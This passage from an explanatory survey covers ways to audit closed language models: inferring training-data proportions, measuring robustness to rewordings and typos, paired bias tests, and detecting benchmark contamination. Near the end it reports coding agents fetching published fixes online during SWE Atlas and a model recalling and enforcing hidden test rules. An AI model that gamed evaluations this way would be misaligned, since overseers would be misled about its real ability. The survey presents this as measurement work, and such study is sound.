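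The success of this method depended on how the model was trained. When Llama 3 was trained to predict the whole conversation, on datasets with 30%, 50% and 70% female patients, the average errors were 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The errors rose to between 6 and 24 points when it was trained to predict only the doctor's reply. Gender appears mostly in the patient's text, so models trained only on the replies probably relied on what they had learned in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, 63% of the patients that Llama 3 generated were female.

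Estimates of diagnoses also need this comparison with the original model. The true shares were 5.1% for mental disorders, 12.7% for digestive disorders and 10.6% for childbirth.

| Average error for Llama 3, in percentage points | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| After training on whole conversations | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
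| After training on replies only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The output moved towards the true proportions in every case, but the estimate for childbirth remained far off. More samples would not fix this, because with thousands of continuations the random error is already well below one percentage point. Asking the model directly for the percentage was unreliable. One model's answer was within 0.2 points for digestive disorders, but another's was off by an average of 20 points for mental disorders.

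The second method is to train 35 or more shadow models on data with known proportions and measure how word frequencies in their output, such as those of "his" and "her", change with the share of women. It also keeps the prompts fixed. For Llama 3 models trained only on replies, it reduced the errors for gender to between 7 and 11 points. However, it requires similar data and knowledge of the dataset's size and how the company trained the model, and an outsider would seldom have all of this for a closed product. When Huang and colleagues used the wrong base model for the shadow models, the errors rose to about 20 points at two of the proportions.

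Later training can also distort these estimates. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) steered a model's output towards a chosen proportion using GRPO and DPO, two alignment methods that normally steer a model towards preferred answers. With a target of 50% women, the sampling method's average error on models trained on whole conversations rose from 3.5 points to 13.6 with GRPO and 17.4 with DPO. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. The model's answers to medical questions were about as good as before. These experiments do not show that ordinary alignment training, with no such target, has the same effect.

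The defence left some information exposed, raising the error of the word-frequency method only from 3.3 points to 8.2 with GRPO and 6.9 with DPO. Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts that they had not used to build the defence, including rewordings of the originals. This was the only step that varied the input. GRPO gave less protection on these prompts, where the error was 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. The frequency of "her" in responses to them still followed the true share of women almost as closely as it had before the defence.

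In another test, the defence made the estimate more accurate. A particular kidney-function formula appeared in 3%, 5% or 7% of the training examples, and the developer's target was 5%. For models trained only on replies, GRPO reduced the sampling method's average error from 20.8 points to 2.0, because the target happened to be close to the true proportion. An outsider who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model learned a proportion from its data or the developer chose it.

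## Robustness of closed models to changes that preserve meaning

A closed model's robustness is easier to measure than any property of its training data, because it depends only on how the model behaves now. The tester needs questions with known answers, altered versions of those questions, and enough queries to average out sampling noise. The main difficulty is separating that noise from the effect of the wording.

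### Choosing and checking the changes

Measuring robustness requires a source of perturbations, such as a paraphrasing program, a list of prompt formats, a generator of typing errors or a random order for the options in a multiple-choice question. Each source defines a different distribution of inputs, and a model that performs well on one may fail on another. The source's settings can also affect the result, since a generator of typing errors might misspell one word per question or garble half the words.

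The tester must then confirm that the correct answer has not changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had one model write rewordings and discarded those that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. They kept a rewording only if other models judged it equivalent and a separate program found that each version implied the other. On 1,072 pairs, people agreed with these decisions 97% to 98% of the time. The 2% to 3% disagreement can matter when the effect being measured is only a few points.

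The tester also has to repeat the unchanged prompt, even if the interface accepts a temperature of zero. Faghih and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 902 school mathematics questions and their rewordings, with the same settings and no deliberate randomness. Between the two runs, 1.2% of the outcomes for individual rewordings changed, which altered the estimated success rate for 5.5% of the questions.

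### A paired comparison of 200 questions

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when rewording the questions changes which ones it answers correctly. For example, a model might answer 160 of 200 questions correctly in both their published wording and a new wording, scoring 80% each time. Comparing its answers question by question shows whether it got the same ones right.

| | Correct in the new wording | Wrong in the new wording |
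|---|---|---|
| Correct in the published wording | 136 | 24 |
| Wrong in the published wording | 24 | 16 |

The outcome changed for 48 questions, or 24%, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

To find out how much of this is noise, the tester submits both versions a second time. Suppose 18 outcomes (9%) differ between the two runs of the published wording, and 18 also differ between the two runs of the new wording. Subtracting this 9% baseline from the 24% leaves 15 percentage points that noise does not explain.

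The subtraction has an exact meaning. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's chances of answering a question correctly in the two wordings. Answers to different wordings disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$, averaged over the two wordings. The difference is

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

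which the tester averages over all the questions. An average of 0.15 could mean that 15% of the questions switch between always right and always wrong. It could also mean that the model's chance of success rises or falls by 50 points on 60% of them. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the 15 points is about 7 points.

The change in the total score has its own margin of error. When 48 outcomes change, this margin is also about 7 points, so equal totals in this test do not rule out a true fall of 5 points.

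The example also shows how much the result depends on starting only with questions the model got right. Of those 160 questions, 24 (15%) fail in the new wording, but about 9 would have failed if the tester had repeated the original wording. *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier paper by the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found mismatches between wordings on up to 23% or more of questions, even though total accuracy usually changed little. The rates were even higher among questions the models first got right, where a noise baseline matters most.

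### The noise baseline on real models

The later study by Faghih and colleagues provides such a baseline for two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and two open ones. They took 402 questions from three benchmarks, wrote seven equivalent wordings of each and sampled five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, including all six with closed models, and the difference exceeded sampling error in each of the 11. For the open model Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated answers.

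Faghih and colleagues call the share of wordings in which a model answers a question correctly its *accessibility*, $A_q$, which is average robustness for a single question. If a user tries $k$ random wordings, the chances that at least one succeeds and that all succeed are, on average over questions,

$$E_q[1-(1-A_q)^k]\quad\text{and}\quad E_q[A_q^k]$$

Suppose one model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, while another always answers 80% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both average 80%, but if each question is asked in five wordings, the first model gets all five right on 33% of questions and the second on 80%. The first gets at least one right on almost every question, and the second on 80%.

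GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from 2026, had nearly the same average score as the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on a benchmark of calls to software tools. But it was 9.6 points ahead on getting all five wordings of a request right and 6.8 points behind on getting at least one right. Getting all five right matters more to a hospital that acts on each answer without checking it, while getting at least one right matters more to a programmer who can run a test and try again.

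### Prompt format and the scoring of answers

Interest in this kind of sensitivity grew after *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the format of prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), its method, FormatSpread, isolates choices such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and reports how much performance varies as a result. On one task, the open model LLaMA-2-13B was 76 percentage points more accurate with the best format than with the worst. This figure is an extreme, because the gap tends to grow as testers try more formats and tasks.

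Some of the sensitivity measured in such studies comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, when they used the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When they instead let it write an answer and had another model judge whether it was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

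With this kind of scoring, total accuracy was also stable for the three closed models in the study, with standard deviations of 0.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and 2.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the Gemini figure dropped to 0.5 when GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the judge, so most of the apparent variation came from the judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to templates is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their human check supports this for total scores but not for individual answers. People graded GPT-4.1 mini's answers under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same under every template for only 68% of 50 competition mathematics problems and 88% of 50 short factual questions. Some of the changes may be noise, since the study didn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. If noise altered 1% of answers, up to 11% of questions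 would show at least one change in 12 attempts. That is nearly enough to explain the 12% of factual questions whose verdicts changed, but not the 32% of mathematics problems.

### Typing errors, padding and rewordings

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test on more recent closed models. It applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On the unaltered questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. The table gives the fall in average accuracy, in percentage points, for ten of the changes, with negative numbers showing improvement.

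| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces inserted | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Quotation marks before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Line breaks before and after the prompt | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| A persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Reworded with synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 |
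| Reworded with a different sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Rewording barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points. Padding had little effect on either model, although quotation marks lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 21.6 points. Damage to the words themselves lowered both closed models' scores about as much as it lowered those of the open models.

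The study's main weakness is its noise estimate. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss after rewording runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, but it describes how the average would vary with a different choice of benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from the variation between runs of the same prompt. However, random noise would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of questions, so it is unlikely to have caused a fall of 9 points.

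A systematic fault is harder to rule out. Ten of the 15 changes, including one that only added spaces around punctuation, each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Losses this similar could have a shared cause. For example, the scoring program may have missed correct answers because it accepted an answer only inside a particular tag.

The changes may also have altered the meaning of more questions than the check found. A model used as a judge checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes (typing errors, deleted words, split words and merged words) and flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. But the judge agreed with human experts in 94% of cases. Since it passed almost every question, the experts must have objected to about 6% of them if the samples were comparable. If a model's accuracy on those questions fell from 79% to the 25% expected from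 guessing among four options, its overall accuracy would fall by about 3 points.

Romanou and colleagues also split the total variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects stable differences in difficulty between questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects changes in outcome for the same question. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up more than 25% of the total variation for the closed models and about half for most open ones. The paper treats this share as an upper bound because it includes noise. A high share need not mean that a model often fails. If a model answered every question correctly in 95% of wordings, $V_{\text{item}}$ would be zero and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ would account for all the variation.

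### Whether newer models are less sensitive

The best evidence that models have become more robust comes from tests of formatting changes. Adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points, far below the extremes that Sclar and colleagues found. But the studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so part of the difference may not be due to progress in the models.

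Training on varied prompts is one plausible cause of improvement. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Nano model on a mixture in which 75% of prompts had varied instructions and answer formats. The accuracy of early Nemotron models had varied by up to 15 points when the same question was phrased differently. Nvidia says the new mixture roughly halved the variation on four kinds of benchmark. This is a company's account of its own product, and developers of closed models seldom publish comparable details.

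In some model families, larger models are more robust to rewording. Faghih and colleagues compared successive sizes of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 models. On average, moving up one size raised the share of school mathematics questions that a model answered correctly in every tested wording from 68% to 81%. On MMLU, a collection of exams, the share rose from 47% to 56%. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which variation across prompts was slightly greater for the largest Llama 2 chat model than for the smallest, although the largest performed better on average.

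Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on robustness, which matters because several of the newest closed models always reason. When Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, the share of school mathematics questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 71% to 78%. On MMLU, that share fell from 52% to 41%, although total accuracy fell only 3 points. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points from three word-level changes, and still lost 2.4 when asked to reason step by step.

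There is little evidence about the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on a creative task, in which each model described imaginary alien creatures and judges scored their novelty. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, with 10 responses to each, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. GPT-6 Astra ranked last of the four models with one rewording and first with another.

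Averages of 10 responses are imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, two such averages would often differ by 1 point, and sometimes by nearly 2, even if the wording had no effect. One rewording raised all four models' averages, which suggests a real effect. But it replaced "creature" with "organism", which also covers plants and microbes, so it may have changed the task.

Newer closed models are therefore probably less sensitive to format than early ones. Their total scores are also often stable under clean rewordings, though GPT-5 may be an exception. There is no good evidence that they handle typing errors or missing words any better. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, suggests that sensitivity has shifted to other parts of the prompt, such as the requested output format and the available tools. None of these studies tests GPT-6 Astra or Claude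 Opus 5.5 on questions with known answers and compares the results with a baseline from repeating the same prompts.

### Tested changes, averages and worst cases

GPT-5's fall of 9.3 points shows its sensitivity to one typing-error program on six benchmarks. It does not give the model's average robustness to typing errors, which depends on which errors people make, how often they make them, and the choice of questions. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines the robustness of a whole model as an average over two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the changes to them. This definition counts only whether the output stays the same, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly robust, although users usually care about accuracy as well.

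Worst-case robustness is a much stronger claim, because it requires a correct answer to every wording that preserves a question's meaning. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, the median model answered 71% of MMLU questions correctly as published, but only 46% correctly in every wording tested, usually about seven per question. Testing more wordings could lower that figure but not raise it, so the median model has worst-case robustness on at most 46% of the questions.

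Noise also complicates the worst case, because a model with some randomness will eventually fail on any wording if the tester repeats it often enough. A workable definition therefore has to set a tolerance, for example that no permitted wording fails more than 5% of the time. A tester who finds a failure should repeat that exact wording before calling it a counterexample.

### Invariances that two models share

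Changes that do not affect a model's output can also reveal something about the model, which is said to be *invariant* to them. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, used these invariances to compare commercial models with GPT-2, an older model with public weights.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence $x$, they searched for synonym replacements that changed GPT-2's output as little as possible:

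$$C(x;m_1)=\arg\min_{x'\ne x}\lVert m_1(x)-m_1(x')\rVert_1$$

Here $m_1(x)$ is GPT-2's pair of probabilities for the two labels, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Rawal and Toneva searched for changes that leave this output the same, whereas boundary search is used to find changes that alter the label. They then gave the original and altered sentences to a commercial model. Their "hard" score is the share of pairs for which the commercial model also keeps its label. The "soft" score is higher when the two models' probabilities shift in similar ways.

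The score measures whether the same change leaves each model's label unchanged, which ordinary agreement rates do not capture. The models can share an invariance even if their labels differ, as when GPT-2 labels both versions of a sentence positive and the commercial model labels both negative.

Rawal and Toneva used 100 sentences and estimated the commercial models' probabilities by sampling repeatedly. Among OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, the larger ones shared more invariances with GPT-2. Two of these models labelled 94% of the sentences correctly but differed substantially in how many invariances they shared with GPT-2. With only 100 sentences, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

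A high score is weak evidence that two models have a common origin, such as shared training data or training one model on the other's output. A program that labels every sentence "positive" would get a perfect hard score with any reference model. Good models developed separately should also score highly, because doing the task well includes ignoring harmless synonyms. In Rawal and Toneva's experiments, larger models tended to share the invariances of models of every size, so general ability alone could raise the score.

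Rawal and Toneva did not test whether models shared an origin. Such a test would need models with known ancestry and unrelated models of similar ability for comparison, and it should use changes that ought to affect a competent model's response. If a misplaced "not" has no effect on two models' responses but usually affects those of unrelated models, a shared origin becomes more likely, though similar training methods could still produce the same error.

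### Matched pairs and personal attributes

The paired method also works for personal attributes that should not affect a decision. A tester can submit the same job application under two names that suggest different ethnic groups and compare the model's recommendations.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose that a tester submits 1,000 applications, each under two names, and the model recommends an interview only under the first name in 60 cases and only under the second in 30. The interview rates differ by 3 percentage points. If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven among 90 changed decisions would occur about twice in 1,000 tests. If the split were 45 to 45, repeating the prompts would show whether the model was inconsistent or was reacting to names in ways that cancelled out.

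This test differs from the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in approval rates between groups of different people. A lender's model could treat matched applications identically and still approve one group less often because its members have lower incomes on average. A name can also suggest age, class or nationality, so a tester needs to try many names per group before attributing an effect to ethnicity.

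In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked for judgements about the writers. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning. The prompts never stated the writer's race. In hypothetical decisions, the models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The pairs with the same meaning provide the strongest evidence, because differences in content cannot easily explain their results. However, they do not separate the effect of race from the effects of other things a dialect may suggest, such as class or region.

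In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested hiring decisions by models including the closed models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. These are older models, so the size and direction of the effect may differ in current ones.

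### Whether artificial prompts predict behaviour in use

The hiring results show that relying on simplified prompts can be misleading. A tester who used only the short prompt could have found no bias and wrongly assumed the same of a product that gives the model a page of company information. One likely reason is that a small preference can more easily change a decision near the threshold. It seldom changes the outcome when a prompt leads the model to accept nearly everyone, but it can often do so when only a tenth of candidates can pass.

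Tests of wording can overstate or understate the effect of the variation found in real use. Brittlebench's default settings give each word a 50% chance of typing errors, and each character the same chance. Few people make that many errors, so the results probably overstate the loss in performance from ordinary mistakes. Rewordings written by models may understate the effect of real variation. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such rewordings can make a question easier, either because they standardise its language or because models do better with text written by models. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their wordings approximate what users might write but were not taken from real users.

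Ordinary use of a model also differs from a benchmark run. People may add background, ask for an explanation or correct a misunderstanding, and a product may insert hidden instructions before their text. A hospital could test whether its staff's phrasing affects the answers by collecting 200 questions they have typed, having a clinician write a clear version of each, and submitting both versions twice through the product the staff use, for a total of 800 queries. Unlike the results of a general benchmark, these would apply directly to those staff and that version of the product, but the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

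## Closed models on altered benchmark tasks

A model that relies on a benchmark's published answers should do worse when the tasks are altered, such as by changing the numbers. Researchers therefore compare a model's score on a published benchmark with its score on altered or newly written tasks, and often treat a lower score on the latter as evidence that the developer trained on the benchmark. Unlike the permutation test, this comparison requires only text access, so anyone can run it on a closed model. However, scores also fall for reasons unrelated to training data.

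### Replicas, new numbers and broken methods

For the train question (14:10 to 16:45), a *fresh replica* is a new question of the same kind, such as "A film starts at 19:20 and ends at 21:35. How long is it?" A tester can instead keep the train and change its times. A more drastic change makes simple subtraction fail. If the train arrives at 16:45 local time in a country whose clocks are an hour ahead, subtracting the times gives an answer an hour too long.

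The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. In the time-zone version, a model could answer "2 hours 35 minutes" because it recalled the published answer or because it subtracted the clock times without adjusting for the time zones. If the tester also moves the arrival to 17:05, the correct answer is 1 hour 55 minutes, unadjusted subtraction gives 2 hours 55 minutes, and only recall gives 2 hours 35 minutes.

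Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new school problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The set, GSM1k, was written to match the style and difficulty of a public benchmark, GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to show larger drops, which is some evidence of memorisation.

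In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on average than on the original questions, though GPT-4o's score barely changed. If the original numbers were another random draw, the original score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 51 scores. That assumption is doubtful because people who write school problems tend to pick convenient numbers, such as 20 and 50, while a program may pick 37 and 83.

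*MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, one that kept the original solution method valid and one that made it fail. On the problems where the method failed, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some wrong answers used the original method without any check that it still applied. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

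### What a fall in score measures

Suppose that a model can solve a share $s$ of the questions by skill and has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of them, independently of their difficulty. If memorised answers are no help on the altered questions, which are otherwise equally hard, the fall in score is

$$D=[s+m(1-s)]-s=m(1-s)$$

A model that can solve 30% of the questions without memorisation and has memorised half of the answers scores 35 points lower on new questions, while one that can solve 95% scores only 5 points lower even if it has memorised every answer. The similar scores of the strongest models on GSM8K and GSM1k therefore do not show that their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data. For a model that scores about 90% on both sets, the difference also has a margin of error of about 2 points.

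A large drop in score may only mean that the altered questions are harder. To check, a tester can give both versions to people, or to a model released before the benchmark, which cannot have trained on it. The older model should have similar ability, because the size of a drop depends on the starting score. If the tested model drops from 90% to 75% and the older one from 70% to 58%, the tested model has lost 3 more percentage points, but both have lost about a sixth of their correct answers.

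Some altered questions may also be faulty. The new numbers may leave a problem without a solution, or the answer key may still contain the old answer. If 5% of the questions have such faults and the model solves 80% of the rest, its score falls from 80% to 76%. People who solve each altered question unaided can find many of these faults. For coding tasks, the tester can also write a second correct solution and check that the new tests accept it.

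As with rewordings, altering unpublished questions in the same way controls for general brittleness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline for recent closed models. Its new benchmark has 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but got all four prompts in a family right only 86% of the time on average.

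Most of that gap could arise without any special sensitivity to the variants, because a model that fails 3% of prompts at random would get all four prompts right in $0.97^4$, or 89%, of families. The results still show that strong closed models sometimes fail a close variant of an easy question they have just solved, so a fall of two or three points is weak evidence of memorisation. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the errors, so the baseline failure rate is probably lower for easy text questions, though it could be much higher for long coding tasks.

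The developer may also have trained the model on similar tasks without using the benchmark's own items, for example by generating thousands of school problems in the style of GSM8K. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and reserve "benchleaking" for training on the test items. Close replicas help distinguish the two, because practice on similar problems should help as much with the replicas as with the originals, whereas memorised answers help only with the originals.

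The distinction is harder to draw when the replicas differ more from the original style, because the benefit of practice fades too. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), Shibaev and colleagues found that optimising a model for one coding benchmark brought limited gains on others. A model's score may therefore fall sharply on a heavily altered task even if the model never trained on the original.

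### Rewording as a test for overfitting

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) introduced C-BOD, a method that tests for overfitting only by rewording benchmark questions. They reworded the questions in MMLU, a collection of exams, and compared each model's answers to the original and reworded versions. Accuracy fell by about 2% on average across 26 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 20 of them. They interpret such drops as a sign that models depend on the benchmark's familiar wording.

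The significance test compares the number of answers that become wrong with the number that become right. With MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, even a small imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. If 900 answers become wrong and 700 become right, the score falls by only 1.4 points, but the imbalance is five times its standard error. The test can therefore distinguish a fall in score from random noise, but it does not identify the cause.

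Faulty rewordings could explain much of the fall in accuracy. If a model can only guess among the four options on 3% of the reworded questions, it loses about 1.7 points when its accuracy is 80%, but only about 0.8 when it is 50%. Faulty rewordings alone would therefore make better models lose more, which is the pattern Cohen-Inger and colleagues found. Rewording unpublished exam questions with the same program would show how much of the fall remains when the models cannot have seen the original questions.

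### Coding tasks with changed requirements

The main recent test of altered tasks covers coding agents, models that edit files and run programs until they finish a task. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. According to Qin and colleagues, the original report found that such changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

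Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models in November 2026. The last column of the table uses the formula above to calculate the share of solutions each model would have had to memorise if memory explained the entire fall.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall, in points | Implied share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 35% |
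| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 49% |

Both models are open-weight, so the replication is only indirect evidence about closed models. Anyone can download Kimi's weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

Kimi's fall was 2.5 points larger than DeepSeek's, which is equivalent to about two tasks out of 89. Qin and colleagues ran each original task four times and each altered one twice. If all tasks in a set were equally hard, with success rates $p_o$ for the originals and $p_a$ for the altered versions, the standard error of a fall would be

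$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{89}\left(\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{4}+\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{2}\right)}$$

This gives standard errors of 4.3 points for DeepSeek and 4.0 for Kimi. Each fall is more than three times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. But the difference between the two falls has a margin of error of about 11 points, and reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 1,900 tasks. These figures are approximate because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the result is too imprecise to rank the two models by how much they rely on familiar tasks.

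Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks. They treat the falls as signs of this benchmaxxing, but not as proof that the tasks were in the training data. Geeky Gadgets' *DeepSWE AI Coding Model Benchmark Finally Solves AI Training Data Contamination* describes DeepSWE's tasks as newly written, not taken from existing code changes on GitHub, so no developer could have trained on them before they were published. After publication, keeping the tasks out of training data depends on developers choosing to exclude them.

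An unusual requirement can also make a task harder for a model that has never seen the original. If a model followed each new requirement only about 82% of the time and otherwise worked as well as before, its score would fall by roughly the observed amount. A model released before DeepSWE would be a good control, because any fall in its score could come only from the alterations. Geeky Gadgets gives error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's grading, which are far too low to explain the falls in score, but the rewritten tests in MaxxBench could have more faults.

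A tester could also run the original tests on the failed solutions. If most pass, the agents solved the original task instead of the altered one, either from memory or because they overlooked the change. Close matches to the published reference solutions, down to arbitrary details such as variable names, would make memory the more likely explanation. A model that had memorised a third or half of the solutions should produce many such matches.

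Agents can also look up a solution during the test. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects, had to be changed because closed models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started fetching the projects' own fixes online or from installed packages. An altered task has no published fix, so an agent that copied the fix for the original task would score lower on the altered one even if nothing about the task had been in its training data. Blocking internet access, removing later versions of the code and reading the agent's command log would largely rule out such copying.

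### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

Some coding benchmarks check a solution with tests that the agent cannot see. If the agent follows a rule found only in those tests, it may have learned the rule in training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker looked for such cases using Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Their report is not peer reviewed.

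Qin and colleagues repeated part of the study. They let each model attempt 63 tasks once and had an automatic judge look for hidden rules in the model's output. In a separate test on 66 tasks, they prefilled the start of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions.

| Measurement | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Original report: attempts that state a hidden rule | 23.3% | 0% |
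| Replication: tasks with a hidden rule stated during normal work | 14.3% (9 of 63) | 1.6% (1 of 63) |
| Replication: tasks with a hidden rule in the listed instructions | 51.5% (34 of 66) | 9.1% (6 of 66) |

The newer model stated hidden rules more often in every comparison. Even in the smallest comparison, it was flagged on nine tasks and the other model on one. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

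The judge's decisions are harder to trust than the difference between the models. The judge has to decide whether two differently worded rules are the same, whether the rule appeared earlier in the task or a program's output, and whether the model recalled it or made a sensible guess, so Qin and colleagues call the flagged statements "candidates". In one example, the task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task does not mention them. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so a model could produce plausible ones without having seen the test.

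Another example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation. There was a physical reason to add it, but the model rejected it because it believed its instructions didn't allow it. The task has no such rule, and the model's answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts. To estimate how often the judge is wrong, a tester could run the judge on tasks written after the model's release, or ask the judge to look for invented rules that are as plausible as the real ones.

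Editing the task so that it contradicts the hidden rule gives stronger evidence. Suppose a hidden test requires results rounded to three decimal places, but the task doesn't mention rounding. The tester adds an instruction to round to five. A model that has never seen the test has a clear reason to use five, while one that learned the old rule may still use three. Qin and colleagues report that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying old rules in Schaeffer and Räuker's version of this experiment. The rates from Qin and colleagues' own replication are for how often the models stated hidden rules, which is a weaker test.

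After an edit contradicts a rule in the hidden test, the old rule is a much less reasonable guess, so guessing no longer explains why a model follows it. The model may still have overlooked the new instruction, or used three decimal places because that is a common default. A tester can measure both effects with comparison edits, which contradict equally common conventions that no hidden test checks. If a model keeps the old rule in 40% of the edited tasks but ignores only 4% of the comparison edits, it is ten times as likely to ignore an edit when a hidden test contains the rule.

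Even then, the model may not have trained on the text of the tests. A developer may have used the benchmark for reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that passed the hidden tests, and the model could have learned the rules by trial and error. Either way, the benchmark influenced the training, so the model's score on it no longer measures performance on unfamiliar tasks.

The edited-task experiment suits closed models because the tester needs only the final output. The other probes need more access. Anthropic's newest interfaces reject prefilled answers and omit the reasoning text by default, so an outsider could not reproduce the instruction-listing test on them.

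### Test items written out in full

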